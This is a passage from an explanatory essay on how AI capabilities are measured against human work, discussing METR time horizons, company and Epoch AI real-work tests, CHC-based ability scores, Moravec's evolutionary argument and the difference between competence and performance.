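Nearly all these tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and computer security. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, such as driving and using ordinary computer programs. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but their lengths differed greatly, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all paid work. If a model's horizon is a thousand times shorter for one kind of work than for another, the shorter horizon must double about ten times to reach the longer one's present length.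 That would take almost six years if horizons doubled every seven months, as they did on average between 2019 and early 2025, and more than three years if they doubled every four months.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported METR's results on a new set of tasks, including longer and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a second-hand summary of the findings. Models were still improving exponentially at some kinds of work, but they were weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

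### Tests on real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that hardly any penalize mistakes or involve limited resources, and that none require working with others. He also thinks METR timed too few people and that the sample was biased. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the measurements about whether AI will soon replace office workers. This goes too far, since a model that completes 12-hour programming tasks can clearly do more than one that can only manage four-minute tasks. But his criticisms are good reasons not to equate "12 hours" with a day and a half of work at an ordinary job.

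Companies have begun to measure how well AI does their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The kind of work mattered as much as the length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

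These agents succeeded slightly less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours, eight months after METR had estimated that a publicly available model had an even chance on 12-hour tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such figures to argue that the best-known measurements greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. He is probably right that real work is harder for AI. But in seven months, OpenAI's success rate doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones, so progress on real work has also been fast.

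In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) at Epoch AI tested six models on tasks that Epoch's employees do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that score highest on its index of AI capabilities.

### One distance to human level?

People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do better than average on others, so a short exam can reveal a lot about a candidate. If a mathematician had proved the Riemann hypothesis, we could be sure they could count coffee mugs. We can't infer one ability from another in this way with AI, so we have to test each one separately.

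In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a systematic way to score AI against human abilities. They took ten abilities, including mathematics, reasoning, vision and several kinds of memory, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model that groups abilities by how people's test results vary together. Each ability was worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 would mean matching a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57, with both scoring zero for storing new long-term memories.

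Developers have released much better models since then, but the method can still make a system seem closer to human level than it is. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for storing memories would score 90, even though someone with Molaison's injury could have a similar profile, and he could never have learned a new profession. The ten scores are more informative than their total. Hendrycks and his colleagues also warn about "capability contortions", in which a strength masks a weakness, such as when a model rereads a very long text instead of remembering it. This should not matter for work where the answers are just as good, but rereading becomes hopeless when the relevant experience fills several years.

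AI's abilities are so uneven that "how far is AI from human level?" may have no single answer. AI is better than nearly everyone at proving theorems, slightly unreliable at looking at pictures, and seems well behind people at judging which research is worth doing. We could average these abilities, but we would have to decide how much each one counts. We could instead use the weakest one, since human-level AI has to match people at nearly everything. By that measure, there may never be a time when AI is about as capable as a person, because it could be far better than people at most other things by the time its last important weakness disappears.

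### Did anyone predict this profile from the brain?

The argument from size compares one figure for the whole brain with one for the machine, so it can't predict which tasks will be easy or hard for a given model, or explain why.

The argument from evolution is stronger. In 1988 Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving. He argued that this was because evolution has had far longer to refine seeing and moving than abstract thought. His explanation broadly fits models that make mathematical breakthroughs but can't load a washing machine.

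But Moravec first noticed the pattern by watching computers and robots, then used evolution to explain it. His explanation also has exceptions. Recognising objects is an ancient ability, and some artificial networks now do it as accurately as people, while having become less like the brain. Avoiding obstacles is ancient too, and all nine models managed to steer a robot around them in the warehouse. Planning a research programme is at least as recent an ability as algebra, yet AI is much worse at it than at algebra.

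Newsroom America reports an explanation based on how models are trained rather than on the brain. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a solution. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take years to learn whether the choice was good. This explains the weak judgement better than evolution does, but it doesn't explain the difficulty with counting coffee mugs, since a program can check a count as easily as a proof. Both explanations may be partly right, but the training explanation has the advantage that researchers can test it by finding new ways to check answers and seeing which abilities improve.

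### What direct tests miss

What a system does on a test may differ from what it can do. Psychologists call the underlying ability "competence" and the result on a particular occasion "performance". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who is confused by the wording of a question and so fails a test of whether she understands that other people can hold false beliefs. A language model may also fail the test because it can't answer in the required format, even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. Researchers also sometimes give people instructions and practice trials that they don't give the model.

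Tests can also overstate a model's ability, because the model may have seen the questions during training, or its developers may have concentrated on the kinds of task that well-known tests contain. The comparison with employees at Epoch AI is harder to prepare for, but it covers only one organisation's work, and people have to judge the results, which takes time and leaves room for disagreement.

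Published tests also don't cover models that companies haven't released. No test has yet lasted as long as the work that matters most in many careers. Unless a system learns much faster than a person, researchers might have to watch it for three years to find out whether it can learn a profession in that time, and its developers would probably have replaced it several times by then.
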